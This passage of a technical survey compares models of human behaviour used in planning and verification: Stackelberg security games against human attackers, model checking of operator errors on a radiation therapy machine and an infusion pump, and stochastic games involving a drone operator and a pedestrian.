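Suppose one patrol has to protect two targets. If the patrol is at the target the attacker chooses, both sides get 0. Otherwise the payoffs are:

| Target | Attacker gains | Defender loses |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 1 |

Let x be the probability that the patrol covers A. An attack on A is then worth 1 − x to the attacker, and an attack on B is worth 4x. The two are equal at x = 0.2. Below 0.2, the attacker prefers A and the defender loses more than 8 on average. Above 0.2, he prefers B and she loses an average of x. In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, she therefore covers A with probability 0.2, he attacks B, and she loses an average of 0.2.

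At x = 0.2 the attacker is indifferent, so he could choose A at no cost to himself, and the defender would lose 8. The usual answer is that she can cover A slightly more often. At x = 0.21, choosing A costs him 0.05, and her loss from an attack on B rises only to 0.21. (Because any x above 0.2 will do and there is no smallest one, this game has no weak equilibrium.)

This works only if the attacker notices a difference of 0.05. Even a perfectly rational attacker may not, because he has to estimate the probabilities from what he sees. Suppose he watches the equilibrium plan for 20 days. On average he will see the patrol at A four times, but there is a 41% chance that he will see it there three times or fewer. In that case he will underestimate how well A is guarded and attack it.

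The worst-case plan, which game theorists call maximin, minimizes the defender's largest expected loss. She covers A with probability 10/11, so she loses 0.91 on average whichever target the attacker chooses. This calculation uses only her own losses, so she can't get it wrong by misjudging what he wants.

If the attacker chooses A with probability p, the defender's expected loss under the equilibrium plan is 0.2 + 7.8p. This exceeds 0.91 when p is above 1/11, or about 9%.

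The worst-case plan limits the average loss but doesn't prevent every serious attack, because one in 11 attacks on A still succeeds. It also assumes that the attacker can't see where the patrol is today. If he can, he always attacks the other target, and the defender's average loss doubles to 1.82. She would then do better to keep the patrol at A permanently and lose 1.

### Small mistakes and limited observation

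Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, presented a program called COBRA that allows for both kinds of error. Let U_a(j) be the attacker's average payoff from target j, U_a* his highest payoff from any target, and U_d(j) the defender's payoff if he attacks j. COBRA chooses the patrol probabilities that maximise

the lowest U_d(j) among all targets j with U_a(j) > U_a* − ε.

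The attacker may thus choose any target whose payoff to him is less than ε below that of his best one, and the defender plans for the one that is worst for her. In the example, choosing A instead of B lowers his payoff by 4x − (1 − x) = 5x − 1. To rule out A when ε = 1, she has to raise this difference to 1 by covering A with probability 0.4. Her expected loss is then 0.4 if he attacks B, but still 6 if he attacks A. If ε is above about 3.5, COBRA's plan is the maximin plan.

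For limited observation, COBRA uses a finding from psychology, that people who know nothing about a set of events tend to treat them as equally likely and adjust too slowly as they learn more. If the defender has N possible patrol assignments and uses one of them with probability p, the attacker believes the probability is

p′ = α/N + (1 − α)p,

where α is 1 if he has seen nothing and 0 if he has learned the true probabilities.

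Unlike ε, α doesn't make the plan more cautious. Setting α = 1 assumes that the attacker has seen nothing and expects the patrol at each target half the time, so he expects to gain 2 from attacking B and only 0.5 from attacking A. With ε = 1, COBRA therefore keeps the patrol at B permanently. The defender loses nothing if the attacker chooses B as expected, but loses 10 if he has found out where the patrol is and attacks A.

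Pita and colleagues tested COBRA on 218 people, mostly engineering students, in a game modelled on the airport. Three pirates guarded eight doors, and each player chose one door to rob. Rewards ranged from 1 to 10 points and penalties from −1 to −10. Players started with $8, and each point was worth 15 cents. Before choosing, players saw the pirates' positions for 0, 5 or 20 rounds, or were told the exact probabilities. The researchers used four sets of payoffs, with 40 players for each version of the game.

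The next table gives the defender's results for the first set of payoffs when players knew the exact probabilities. The fourth column is the share of players who chose a door at least as good for the defender as the plan assumed.

| Plan | Result it assumes | Result at the worst door | Players who did as assumed | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.39 | −5 | 12.5% | −2.19 |
| COBRA (α = 0.37, ε = 2.5) | −0.30 | −5 | 95% | −0.33 |
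| Maximin | −1.63 | −1.63 | 100% | between −1.63 and −1 |

The equilibrium plan did worse than the maximin plan, although the players had all the information that the theory requires. COBRA did best by far, yet it left one door unguarded, and the defender would have lost 5 points whenever a player chose that door. COBRA's average of −0.33 means that none of the 40 players did. With so few players, as in Zhu and colleagues' games, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. At that rate COBRA would still beat maximin on average, but its worst possible result is no better than the equilibrium plan's.

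The equilibrium plan beat all the others with the third set of payoffs, where deviations hurt the defender less, when players knew the probabilities. A version of COBRA with α = 0.5 later did slightly better with 40 new players (−1.35 compared with −1.5), but the researchers tried that value only after seeing the first results. The equilibrium and maximin plans were identical for the fourth set of payoffs, which was zero-sum.

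Oddly, an α above zero helped even against players who knew the exact probabilities. Pita and colleagues suggest that people find complicated sets of probabilities hard to reason about. If so, α corrects for something other than limited observation, and nobody can derive its value from how long an attacker has watched.

### Planning for a noisy attacker

COBRA does not account for mistakes that lower the attacker's payoff by more than ε. *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) avoids this cutoff by using the softmax model with sensitivity λ. The model uses the attacker's average payoffs U_a to calculate the probability q(j) that he chooses target j, and the defender maximises her own average payoff, Σ q(j)·U_d(j). Yang and colleagues report that the resulting plans earned the defender significantly more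 than COBRA's in an online version of the doors game.

The equilibrium plan depends on how the attacker breaks the tie between A and B. Because he is indifferent between them, the softmax model predicts that he chooses A half the time, however large λ is. The defender then loses 4.1 on average instead of 0.2.

The best plan against a noisy attacker depends on λ. At λ = 0.76, which researchers estimated for online players, the defender should cover A with probability 0.86, close to the maximin plan, and expects to lose 0.90. At λ = 2, she should cover A with probability 0.58 and expects to lose 0.66. But if she plans for λ = 2 and the true value is 0.76, she expects to lose 1.27, more than with the maximin plan. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) examines the same problem in cybersecurity, where defenders set decoys, and tests whether planning for an imperfect attacker still helps if the defender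 has misjudged how rational he is.

### Bounding the loss by the attacker's own mistake

In 2012, Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed a method that doesn't need λ. It is called MATCH. If b is the attacker's best target, MATCH maximises U_d(b) on the condition that for every other target j that the patrol might leave open,

U_d(b) − U_d(j) ≤ β·(U_a(b) − U_a(j)).

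The left side is the defender's loss if the attacker makes a mistake, and the right side is β times the attacker's own loss from it. With β = 1, she never loses more from his mistake than he does. With β = 0, his mistakes cannot reduce her payoff, which gives the same worst-case bound as maximin. With a very large β, the condition has almost no effect and the result is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

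In the two-target example with β = 1, the defender covers A with probability 11/16, or about 0.69. She loses 0.69 if the attacker chooses B and 3.13 if he chooses A. Choosing A instead of B raises her loss by 2.44 and lowers his payoff by the same amount.

Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with softmax plans on 363 people recruited online, who played 8,823 games with 104 sets of payoffs. Players knew the exact probabilities, and the researchers kept β at 1. Among 100 of these sets, selected to include both similar and very different plans, MATCH did significantly better in 42, the softmax plans did significantly better in 6, and the difference wasn't significant in the other 52.

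The softmax model also predicted the players' choices poorly. A statistical test rejected its predictions in 83 of the 100 sets. The researchers then re-estimated λ separately for 15 of the sets where MATCH had won, and got values from 0.01 to 1.39. With 41 new players and the tailored values, MATCH still did better in eight sets and the softmax plans in none. This doesn't show how tailoring would work in general, because the softmax plans had already lost in all 15 sets. But the spread of values fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that λ varies from game to game.

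### Adding up instead of multiplying

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, suspected that the fault lay in the payoffs that the softmax model used. To calculate an average payoff, a player has to multiply each possible result by its probability. Nguyen and colleagues assumed instead that people simply weigh up the numbers in front of them. For a target with coverage probability x, reward R and penalty P (a negative number), they replaced U_a in the softmax formula with the subjective utility

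w₁·x + w₂·R + w₃·P.

The weights estimated from 33 people's choices in ten games were −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15. Ten percentage points of extra coverage therefore deterred people about as much as a 2.7-point cut in reward. This model's predictions passed the statistical test for 51 of 100 sets of payoffs, compared with 8 for the ordinary softmax model.

With these weights, the model predicts that 99% of attackers would choose A under the equilibrium plan in the two-target example, because the patrol is there only a fifth of the time. This figure is only a rough guide, since the weights come from games with eight targets. But it suggests that the mistake that harms the defender most could also be the most common.

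Nguyen and colleagues tested plans based on this model with 547 people. They used 22 sets of payoffs for which the competing methods gave clearly different plans. The table shows how many sets each method won by a significant margin.

| Players and game | Subjective utility won | No significant difference | MATCH won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
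| Online workers, 24 targets | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| The same, with weights re-estimated for 24 targets | 11 | 10 | 1 |

When MATCH also used subjective utility and a tuned β, the score for online workers with eight targets narrowed to 5–3. Much of the improvement therefore came from a better description of what attracts people, which a robust method can also use.

The 27 experts, who had served in an Israeli military intelligence unit, stood in for real attackers. They played somewhat more rationally than the online workers, with a λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77. Even so, the equilibrium plan did worse against them than the subjective-utility plan in all 22 sets, significantly so in 19. This is the strongest evidence against relying on the equilibrium plan, since one would expect these experts to reason well about an attack. However, they were playing a game for points, and a real attacker would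 have longer to plan and much more to lose.

### Poachers, drones and learning from past attacks

Terrorist attacks on airports are too rare to estimate attackers' weights from. Poaching is much more common, so researchers can build a model from rangers' records. In 2017, Kar, Ford and colleagues reported that decision trees trained on data from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda predicted poaching better than models similar to quantal response. In a month-long field test, rangers sent to areas chosen with the new model found a poached elephant and more than a dozen snares. The predictions were therefore useful, but without comparable patrols elsewhere, we can't tell how much they improved on the rangers' own judgement. The records also leave out any snares that rangers didn't find.

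Other areas offer less data to learn from. In *Beware the Soothsayer*, Ford, Nguyen and colleagues studied the smuggling of goods such as drugs and ivory, and criticised earlier behaviour models for needing unrealistically large amounts of training data.

Attackers can also manipulate a defender who learns from their behaviour. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) describes how attackers can time their attacks so that a defender who relies on past attack frequencies keeps choosing the worse plan. In the two-target example, a defender who has seen only attacks on B might send the patrol there every day and leave A open.

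Some researchers prefer to assume a very capable attacker. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025) assumes that the attacker knows all the defender's probabilities. The researchers acknowledge that surveillance probably wouldn't reveal that much, but argue that planning for a stronger attacker may make the system more robust. This is right in a zero-sum game, where any mistake by the attacker helps the defender, but it can fail when the two sides care about different things. In the two-target example, the equilibrium plan already assumes a perfectly informed attacker, and the defender does worst when the attacker knows less and chooses A by mistake.

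### Between trusting rationality and assuming the worst

The methods give a range of plans for the two-target example:

| Plan | Probability of covering A | Loss if he attacks B | Loss if he attacks A | What choosing A costs him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.20 | 0.20 | 8.0 | 0 |
| COBRA, ε = 1, α = 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| MATCH, β = 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Softmax, λ = 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
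| Maximin | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 3.5 |

The first four plans all beat maximin if the attacker chooses A less than one time in 11, and do worse if he chooses it more often. The threshold is the same for each plan, but the attacker is less likely to cross it when he gives up more points by choosing A. He gives up nothing under the equilibrium plan and 2.4 points under MATCH, which is about 90% of what he could gain by attacking B.

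MATCH has an advantage over the softmax plan if the defender wants a guarantee and not just a good average, because its condition covers every target the attacker might choose, however irrationally. Like passive safety for the robot in the crowd, MATCH allows for any human behaviour but weakens the requirement by letting the defender's loss grow with the attacker's mistake.

This guarantee depends on how accurately the defender estimates what the attacker wants. If he values A at 9 instead of 1, attacking it under the MATCH plan is worth 2.81 to him, while attacking B is worth 2.75. He then chooses A without making any mistake, and the defender loses 3.1.

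She can protect herself against that by setting a limit on her average loss. If the limit is 2, she has to cover A with probability at least 0.8, whatever attackers want or believe. She can then use a behavioural model to choose among the plans that remain. If the model is wrong, she may pick a worse plan than she could have, but her average loss stays within the limit as long as the attacker can't see where the patrol is that day.

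## A radiation therapy machine: generating operator errors systematically

Unlike the attacker at the airport, who profits from the defender's losses, a hospital technician setting up a radiation beam wants the treatment to go well. She knows the procedure but sometimes presses a wrong key. An engineer can model her by starting from the procedure and adding errors to it, without specifying how she values each outcome.

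In *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking* (2012), Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu systematically generated operator errors for a radiation therapy machine based loosely on the Therac-25, which killed several patients in the 1980s. The machine has an electron mode for shallow tissue and an X-ray mode for deeper tissue. X-ray mode uses a beam current about 100 times as strong and puts a spreader in the beam's path to weaken the radiation. If the beam fires at X-ray strength without the spreader, the dose can kill the patient.

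### Writing down the procedure

Human factors engineers, who design equipment around the people who use it, describe a job by breaking goals into activities and activities into single actions. The Enhanced Operator Function Model (EOFM) is a formal language for such descriptions. An activity can have three conditions. On a pump for pain medicine, for example, "change the dose" has these:

- Precondition (when to start): the displayed dose differs from the prescribed one.
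- Repeat condition (when to do it again): the two still differ.
- Completion condition (when to stop): the two match.

EOFM also specifies how the parts of an activity fit together, for instance that the operator does all of them in order or exactly one of them. The procedure for the therapy machine has three activities:

- Select the mode, when the editing screen is showing:
  - press X if the prescription is for X-rays, or
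  - press E if it is for electrons.
- Confirm the data, when a confirmation screen is showing:
  - press Enter if the data match the prescription, or
  - press Up to go back.
- Fire the beam, when the firing screen is showing:
  - press B once the beam is ready, or
  - press Up to go back.

A program translates this into rules for a model checker called SAL. Every activity and action becomes a variable with the value "ready", "executing" or "done". An activity goes from ready to executing when

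start ∧ precondition ∧ ¬completion,

where "start" means that its place in the task lets it begin. The engineer adds models of the screen, the beam and the spreader by hand, and SAL searches the combined system. The safety property is

G ¬(beam_fires ∧ xray_power ∧ spreader_out).

It holds if the technician follows the procedure exactly. SAL needed 0.9 seconds and 1,648 states to prove this.

### Up to K errors

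In 1993 the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel classified errors by what an observer would see. Bolton and colleagues generate the basic types that don't involve timing:

| Error | Example at the therapy machine |
|---|---|
| Omission | not pressing Enter |
| Jump forward | pressing B before confirming the data |
| Jump backward | pressing E again after confirming |
| Repetition | pressing Enter twice |
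| Intrusion | pressing X when the prescription is for electrons |

Their program replaces each action in the procedure with a small structure that lets the technician perform the correct action, skip it, repeat it, or perform other actions before it, after it or instead of it. A counter tracks the number of errors, and once it reaches a limit K, the technician can only act correctly. Errors can combine, so with K = 2 she can also swap two neighbouring steps.

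Raising K enlarges the allowed set of human behaviours. A correct electron treatment takes three key presses: E, Enter, B. The machine has five relevant keys, so there are 125 possible three-key sequences. If the only errors counted are wrong keys pressed in place of right ones, K = 0 allows one of these sequences, K = 1 allows 13, K = 2 allows 61 and K = 3 allows all 125. A large enough K therefore allows the operator to press anything, as in a worst-case analysis.

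### One wrong key

With K = 1, SAL found a way to violate the safety property:

1. The prescription is for electrons, but the technician presses X. The machine moves the spreader into place and sets the beam to X-ray power.
2. She sees X-ray data on the screen and presses Up to go back.
3. She presses E. The spreader moves out, but the beam takes a while to power down.
4. She checks the data, which are now correct, and presses Enter.
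5. The machine reports that the beam is ready, and she presses B. The beam is still at X-ray power, and it fires without the spreader.

Her only error was the first key press. She corrected it following the procedure, but she worked faster than the machine. Bolton and colleagues note that a very similar fault existed in the Therac-25. When they excluded this wrong key press from the search, the original design passed with K = 1, so no other single error in the model leads to the overdose.

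A technician who makes no errors could cause the same accident if a doctor changed the prescription from X-rays to electrons after she had pressed X. She would then go back and press E. The proof for K = 0 does not cover this case because the model fixes the prescription at the start of each run. The error generator still found the fault because pressing X by mistake and correcting it produces the same key presses as a changed prescription.

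The researchers then changed the machine so that the beam becomes ready only when its power is at the correct level.

| K | Original design | New design | States (time) for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | safe | – | 1,648 (0.9 s) |
| 1 | unsafe | safe | 114,708 (47 s) |
| 2, 3 and 4 | – | safe | growing roughly exponentially with K |

In separate tests on very small tasks, the number of states and the verification time also grew about exponentially with K, and they grew faster when the operator had more actions to choose from. With 16 possible actions and K = 8, verifying a task of two actions required more than the computer's 16 GB of memory. The structure that replaces each action contains K places for a repetition and K for a wrong action, and each place adds variables to the model.

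The new design probably doesn't need a limit on operator errors. Selecting a mode moves the spreader at once, and the beam isn't ready until its power is right. As long as changing the mode also cancels the ready signal, no sequence of keys can fire an X-ray beam without the spreader. A check that let the operator press any key at any time could prove this directly. Bolton and colleagues expect such checks to scale better than theirs.

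They give three reasons for using a task model anyway. A check with an unrestricted operator reveals little about what the operator was trying to do when the failure occurred. It can find action sequences that nobody would perform. And some systems always fail it; a pilot can always crash the plane, for example. The first two reasons concern how useful a counterexample is to the designer, and don't weaken a worst-case proof once a design passes. The third is a real limit, but a task model can still show which slips the design of such a system tolerates. Bolton and colleagues suggest combining the methods, using an unrestricted operator for properties that must hold whatever people do and a task model for the rest.

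A "forcing function" is a design feature that prevents an error from going any further, as the new ready signal does. Wan and Bolton propose a classification of these features because loose definitions make it hard to choose one for a given error and to see how much it reduces resilience. For example, a lock that stops a wrong action may also stop an unusual action needed in an emergency.

### Misread conditions

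People also skip or repeat whole activities, for example after an interruption. The first method builds errors from single actions, so it needs a large K to produce these, and a large K also lets in many odd sequences of no interest. In *Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models* (2013), Bolton and Bass therefore generate errors from the conditions on activities. They assume that a person who isn't paying attention may act as if a condition were true when it is false, or the reverse.

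| Change in the activity | Correct if | Slip if |
|---|---|---|
| Ready to executing | start ∧ precondition ∧ ¬completion | start ∧ ¬(precondition ∧ ¬completion): begins it wrongly |
| Ready to done | start ∧ completion | start ∧ ¬completion: skips it |
| Executing again | end ∧ repeat ∧ ¬completion | end ∧ ¬(repeat ∧ ¬completion): repeats it wrongly |
| Executing to done | end ∧ completion | end ∧ ¬completion: stops too early |

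("End" means that the parts of the activity have reached a point where it can finish.) Each slip adds one to the counter, up to K. The counter is the only variable this method adds, and it has K + 1 possible values. In tests with K up to 16, the number of states grew linearly.

Bolton and Bass applied it to the pain pump. A nurse has to enter a dose, a minimum delay between doses and an hourly limit. To keep the model small, they reduce each value to "correct" or "incorrect". The safety property is that the pump never delivers medicine unless all three are correct.

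With K = 1, the nurse can skip changing the delay and accept the wrong value on the display. The researchers tried two remedies. In one, the pump cannot start until the nurse has reviewed the prescription. In the other, the pump stays the same and the hospital trains nurses to review the prescription.

| Design | K | Result | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | safe | 4.1 million | 2 min 46 s |
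| Original | 1 | unsafe | 1.6 million | 1 min 10 s |
| Pump requires a review | 1 | safe | 43.0 million | 23 min 41 s |
| Training requires a review | 1 | safe | 44.5 million | 30 min 14 s |
| Pump requires a review | 2 | unsafe | 85.9 million | 24 min |
| Training requires a review | 2 | unsafe | 5.5 million | 1 min 55 s |

For K = 2, SAL first found failures in which the nurse mistook the delay screen for the final screen. Bolton and Bass judged this unrealistic, removed that error from the model and ran the check again. The failures in the last two rows are more believable. With the modified pump, the nurse skips the delay while programming and again during the review. With the new training, she skips it once and then starts the pump without a review. Bolton and Bass saw no obvious way to prevent either failure.

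The first of these failures shows a weakness in counting errors. The two omissions count separately toward the limit K, but they may have the same cause. Suppose a nurse skips the delay in 1% of cases. If the second omission were independent of the first, both would occur in one case in 10,000. But a nurse who skipped the delay because she believed the displayed value was right will probably believe so again. If she repeats the omission half the time, both occur in one case in 200. A proof for K = 1 can therefore leave out a failure that is half as common as a single omission.

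### One generator for both kinds of error

Each method found a failure that the other could not. A proof that a design tolerates one error therefore depends on which errors are listed.

Bolton (2017), in *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior*, combined the two lists by classifying errors by where a person departs from the task. The person may start something at the wrong time, skip it, restart it, or fail to move on. They may also use the wrong value in an action, such as a mistyped number or a misremembered location. Bolton, Molinaro and Houser, in *A Formal Method for Assessing the Impact of Task-based Erroneous Human Behavior* (2019), built an error generator based on this taxonomy. With one error allowed, it found both the overdose and the wrong prescription, and it confirmed that the earlier remedies also hold for one error from the longer list. Checking the therapy machine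 took under three seconds on a newer computer, while the proof for the repaired pump took almost three hours and involved 1.2 billion states.

Their third case was an Apache attack helicopter patrolling both sides of a border, with friendly targets on one side and hostile ones on the other. The pilot picks a location from the flight computer, flies there, reads out the location over the radio to get clearance, and fires. The requirement that the pilot never fires at a target on the friendly side holds if the pilot follows the procedure. The researchers then allowed errors at one activity or action at a time and found 39 errors that could lead to friendly fire. This took 56 runs and about 34 hours.

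In 23 of the 39, the pilot does something else instead of asking for clearance. In six, the pilot remembers the wrong location, gets clearance for it and fires at the target below, which matches real friendly-fire incidents involving Apaches. In two, the pilot fires by mistake. A better flight computer can help when the pilot misremembers the location, but only a lock on the weapons could stop the pilot from firing by mistake. The researchers had no helicopter on which to test the failures that don't match any known accident.

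### A worker in a robot cell

An engineer could use the same method for a robot cell, a fenced area in a factory where an industrial robot works. Suppose the procedure is to place a part in the cell, step out, close the gate and press start, and that the robot moves only while the gate is shut. The requirement is G ¬(robot_moving ∧ worker_inside). It holds for K = 0. It fails for K = 1 if the start button is within reach from inside the cell, because a worker can forget to step out, pull the gate shut and press start.

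Moving the button out of reach could make the proof succeed while the danger remained. In the new model, the worker inside the cell has "press start" as his next action but can't perform it. In their study of the therapy machine, Bolton and colleagues warn that the model checker abandons a path when the task model can't continue, although a real operator would try something else. This worker might call to a colleague outside to press the button. A sensor that keeps the robot still whenever anyone is inside meets the requirement whatever the workers do, as long as it detects everybody.

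Analysts can also look for such errors by hand. *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* divides the task of helping someone dress into segments and gives examples of user actions that could create a hazard in each. Analysts working this way can include actions the generator has no category for, such as calling a colleague, but they will miss whatever doesn't occur to them.

### How much a limit on errors covers

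A proof that allows for up to K errors covers less of what people do when the task is longer. Suppose an operator gets each key press wrong with probability 1%, independently of the others. The chance of two or more errors is about one in 3,400 in a treatment with three key presses, and about one in 28 in a task with 30. A proof for K = 1 therefore leaves out a share of cases more than a hundred times larger in the longer task. Like the limit on interventions at the shared table, the bound also models people unrealistically, because it assumes that an operator who has made K errors will never make another.

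The proof contains no probabilities, so a common slip and a very rare one count the same. Bolton, Zheng and Kang later added probabilities to the approach in *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior*.

The task model also has to be right. Bolton assumes a trained and practised operator whose errors come from lapses of attention. Someone who has learned the wrong procedure or takes a shortcut to save time may depart from the task model at every step and exceed any reasonable K in a single treatment. Bolton and colleagues accept in their 2019 study that the results could be meaningless if the model doesn't match the real system, and that building a good model takes a lot of observation.

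Even so, these assumptions about people are easier to accept than equilibrium. The engineer doesn't need to know anyone's payoffs or what people believe about each other, and hospitals already write down procedures and train staff to follow them. The error types come from research on human error, and some of the failures they produce match real accidents. Equilibrium predictions often failed in the laboratory. But those experiments measured what thousands of people did, whereas the evidence for the error generators consists of a few case studies. In the therapy machine study, the researchers modelled a device whose fault was already well known.

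A hospital could get better evidence by recording key presses and counting the errors in each treatment. If none of 300 recorded treatments had more than two errors, the hospital could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all treatments do. At 30 treatments a day, a proof for K = 2 could still fail to cover one treatment every three or four days.

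## A drone and its operator: probabilities of human behaviour in stochastic games

An engineer with records of operators' behaviour can give each human action a probability instead of limiting the number of operator errors, and leave open only the choices that can't be estimated from the records. The result is a stochastic game, like the one between the robot arm and the person at the shared table. Researchers have also built such games for a surveillance drone with a human operator and for a robot that shares a sidewalk with a pedestrian.

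### What one player can secure

In a turn-based stochastic game, each state belongs to one player, who picks an action there. The action fixes the probabilities of the possible next states. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Turn-based Stochastic Games*, describe how PRISM-games answers questions about these games. A typical query is

⟨⟨drone⟩⟩ Pmax=? [F target].

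The answer is the highest probability of reaching the target that the drone can secure whatever the other players do. A similar query with R instead of P gives the best expected total of something, such as fuel or time. (The tool's equilibrium queries, used at the street crossing, are a separate kind.)

Suppose a drone can take a long road, which gets it to the target with probability 0.7, or a short one. The short road leads to a checkpoint where the operator chooses between road X, which succeeds with probability 0.9, and road Y, which succeeds with probability 0.6.

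PRISM-games solves such games by value iteration. It gives the target the value 1 and every other state 0, then recalculates the values until they settle. It chooses the action with the highest expected value in the drone's states and the one with the lowest in the operator's states. The checkpoint's value is 0.6 because the operator might pick Y, so the drone takes the long road, which guarantees a 0.7 probability of reaching the target.

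If the operator picked X 80% of the time in past records, the engineer can model her choice as random, with that probability. The drone's probability of success from the checkpoint is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84, so it takes the short road. Only the drone still makes choices, so the game becomes a one-player model called a Markov decision process. The drone's plan looks better, but if this operator always picks Y, the drone succeeds 60% of the time when it could have succeeded 70% of the time.

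### An operator who gets tired

Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2015) compared both treatments on a larger example in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators*. Their drone photographs six waypoints on a road network that includes restricted zones, where flying is dangerous or an enemy is more likely to detect the drone. The drone does most of the piloting. The operator steers the camera and sends the drone round again (a "loiter") when a picture is poor. She also chooses the next road at three of the waypoints, called checkpoints.

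In the first version, everything the operator does is random:

- Her workload is low or high with equal probability.
- She gets a good picture with probability 0.9 when her workload is low and 0.8 when it is high. A less proficient operator has lower values.
- After a set number of camera tasks, such as 10, fatigue multiplies both probabilities by a factor such as 0.7.
- At a checkpoint she picks each road with a fixed probability.

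Together with the drone's 63 positions, this gives a model of about 60,000 states. In one mission the drone had to cover three waypoints, and the goals were to finish quickly and stay out of the zones. With the fastest plan, the drone took an average of about 400 time units and entered a zone an average of 0.75 times. If the mission could take 1,040 time units or more, the drone could avoid the zones entirely.

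Lower accuracy made missions longer. Fatigue mattered less, and the operator's choice of roads mattered most. Much of this is explained by how long each action takes. A rested operator succeeds 85% of the time on average, so she needs about 0.18 extra loiters per waypoint, and a tired one needs about 0.68. Each loiter takes 10 time units, so fatigue adds 5 time units per waypoint, while flying a single road segment takes 60. Feng and colleagues also tried an accuracy of only 0.2 or 0.1, at which the operator needs 5.7 extra loiters per waypoint, and these take almost as long as a road segment.

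The number of zone entries can't be negative, so if the average is zero, the drone enters a zone with probability zero. This guarantee doesn't depend on the exact probabilities of the operator's choices, which affect only the mission time. If a plan avoids the zones when she picks a certain road 5% of the time, it also avoids them when she picks it 50% of the time, because the plan already has to be safe after that choice. The guarantee can fail if she picks a road that has probability zero in the model.

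That can easily happen with the individual plans that Feng and colleagues computed. One imaginary operator always picks roads that avoid the zones, and the plan that uses the least fuel for her needs 8 units. Another tends to send the drone through a zone, perhaps because she is poorly trained or too busy to notice the danger. When fuel is the only objective, the best plan for her uses 5 units. It routes the drone to her checkpoint first because she will then send it through the zone, which is a short cut. The plan saves fuel by relying on a mistake that training should correct.

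### Leaving the route open

In their second version, Feng and colleagues left open the operator's choice of road and the angle at which the drone approaches and leaves each waypoint. They don't think operators are hostile, but an operator may redirect the drone for reasons nobody foresaw, and it may be hard to estimate how often she will choose each road.

An operator with complete freedom at the checkpoints can send the drone round the same three waypoints forever, so it never covers all six. Feng and colleagues consider this unrealistic and exclude it by assuming that, at each checkpoint visit, she leaves the choice to the drone with some fixed probability. If that probability is 0.1, the drone chooses at one visit in ten on average, which is enough to break out of the loop eventually. The probability isn't tied to a particular map, so the designer could measure it during training or from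 past missions.

The drone can complete the three-waypoint mission without this assumption, but the expected time is much longer. Feng and colleagues report around 3,500 time units when the operator never delegates, compared with about 400 for the fastest plan in the fully random model. The larger figure holds for every way of choosing roads. It still depends on the camera model, since the operator's accuracy, workload and fatigue remain random with the same probabilities as before.

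### Assuming that she eventually lets the drone go

Castro, D'Argenio and colleagues (2021), in *Playing Against Fair Adversaries in Stochastic Games with Total Rewards*, adapted the drone example so that the operator can also block the mission by repeatedly asking for a better picture, which keeps the drone loitering over one waypoint forever. They exclude this with a fairness assumption like the one for the railway controller, but without specifying a probability. If the game returns to one of the operator's states infinitely often, she must take each option there infinitely often. A fair strategy satisfies this condition with probability 1 whatever the drone does.

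The assumption is useful only if it ensures that the game ends. Castro and colleagues prove that a computer can check this in polynomial time. In effect, the check replaces the operator with one who picks each of her options with equal probability. If the game then ends with probability 1 from every state, whatever the drone does, it also ends against every fair operator. If it doesn't, some fair operator and some drone strategy can keep the game going.

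For games that pass this check, they also prove that the drone has a best strategy that needs no memory and no random choices. The highest total reward the drone can secure is well defined, and value iteration can find it by starting from values that are too high and working down. Their prototype took under two minutes on a laptop to solve games with about 10,000 states, in which a robot crosses a grid under a hostile traffic light.

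In the drone game, the drone earns a reward for the first good picture of each waypoint, and every flight between waypoints may destroy it. With a 30% chance of loss per flight and a 50% chance that the operator delegates at a checkpoint, the best plan is to try to visit the six waypoints in order. Even if the operator never interferes, the drone survives all five flights only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The order therefore matters a good deal, and with different rewards the best plan changes to collecting more valuable pictures first.

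Fairness puts no upper bound on the expected mission time. A fair operator who releases the drone with probability 1/1,000 after each loiter keeps it there for 999 extra loiters on average, or almost 10,000 time units at 10 per loiter, and a lower probability would make the wait longer. This doesn't affect Castro and colleagues' results, because the reward for a picture is the same however late it comes. They assume fairness only for a player who tries to keep the total reward low, and warn that the results may fail if the roles are swapped. The roles are swapped when the operator tries to make the mission take as long as possible.

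Fairness allows any finite number of loiters, so a drone with two hours' flying time can run out of fuel while its operator is still behaving fairly. A fixed delegation probability is a stronger assumption about her, but it can support a bound on time. If the only goal is to bring the drone home, it is simpler to let it leave by itself after a set number of loiters.

### A pedestrian's next step

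These studies did not derive the operator's probabilities from observations of people. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2016) starts from an existing model of how people walk along a sidewalk in a simulated environment. The walker tries to follow the walkway, avoid obstacles and collect litter. For each of these objectives, a table gives a value for stepping left, straight or right, depending on the distance and angle of the nearest relevant object. Weights describe how much people care about each objective, and researchers estimate them by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do.

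Junges and colleagues placed this walker on a grid. In one of their situations, two obstacles are exactly the same distance away, one ahead to the right and one further round to the left. The tables give these values:

| Objective | Weight | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the obstacle on the right | 0.414 | 0 | −0.67 | −0.32 |
| or avoid the obstacle on the left | 0.414 | −0.01 | 0 | 0 |
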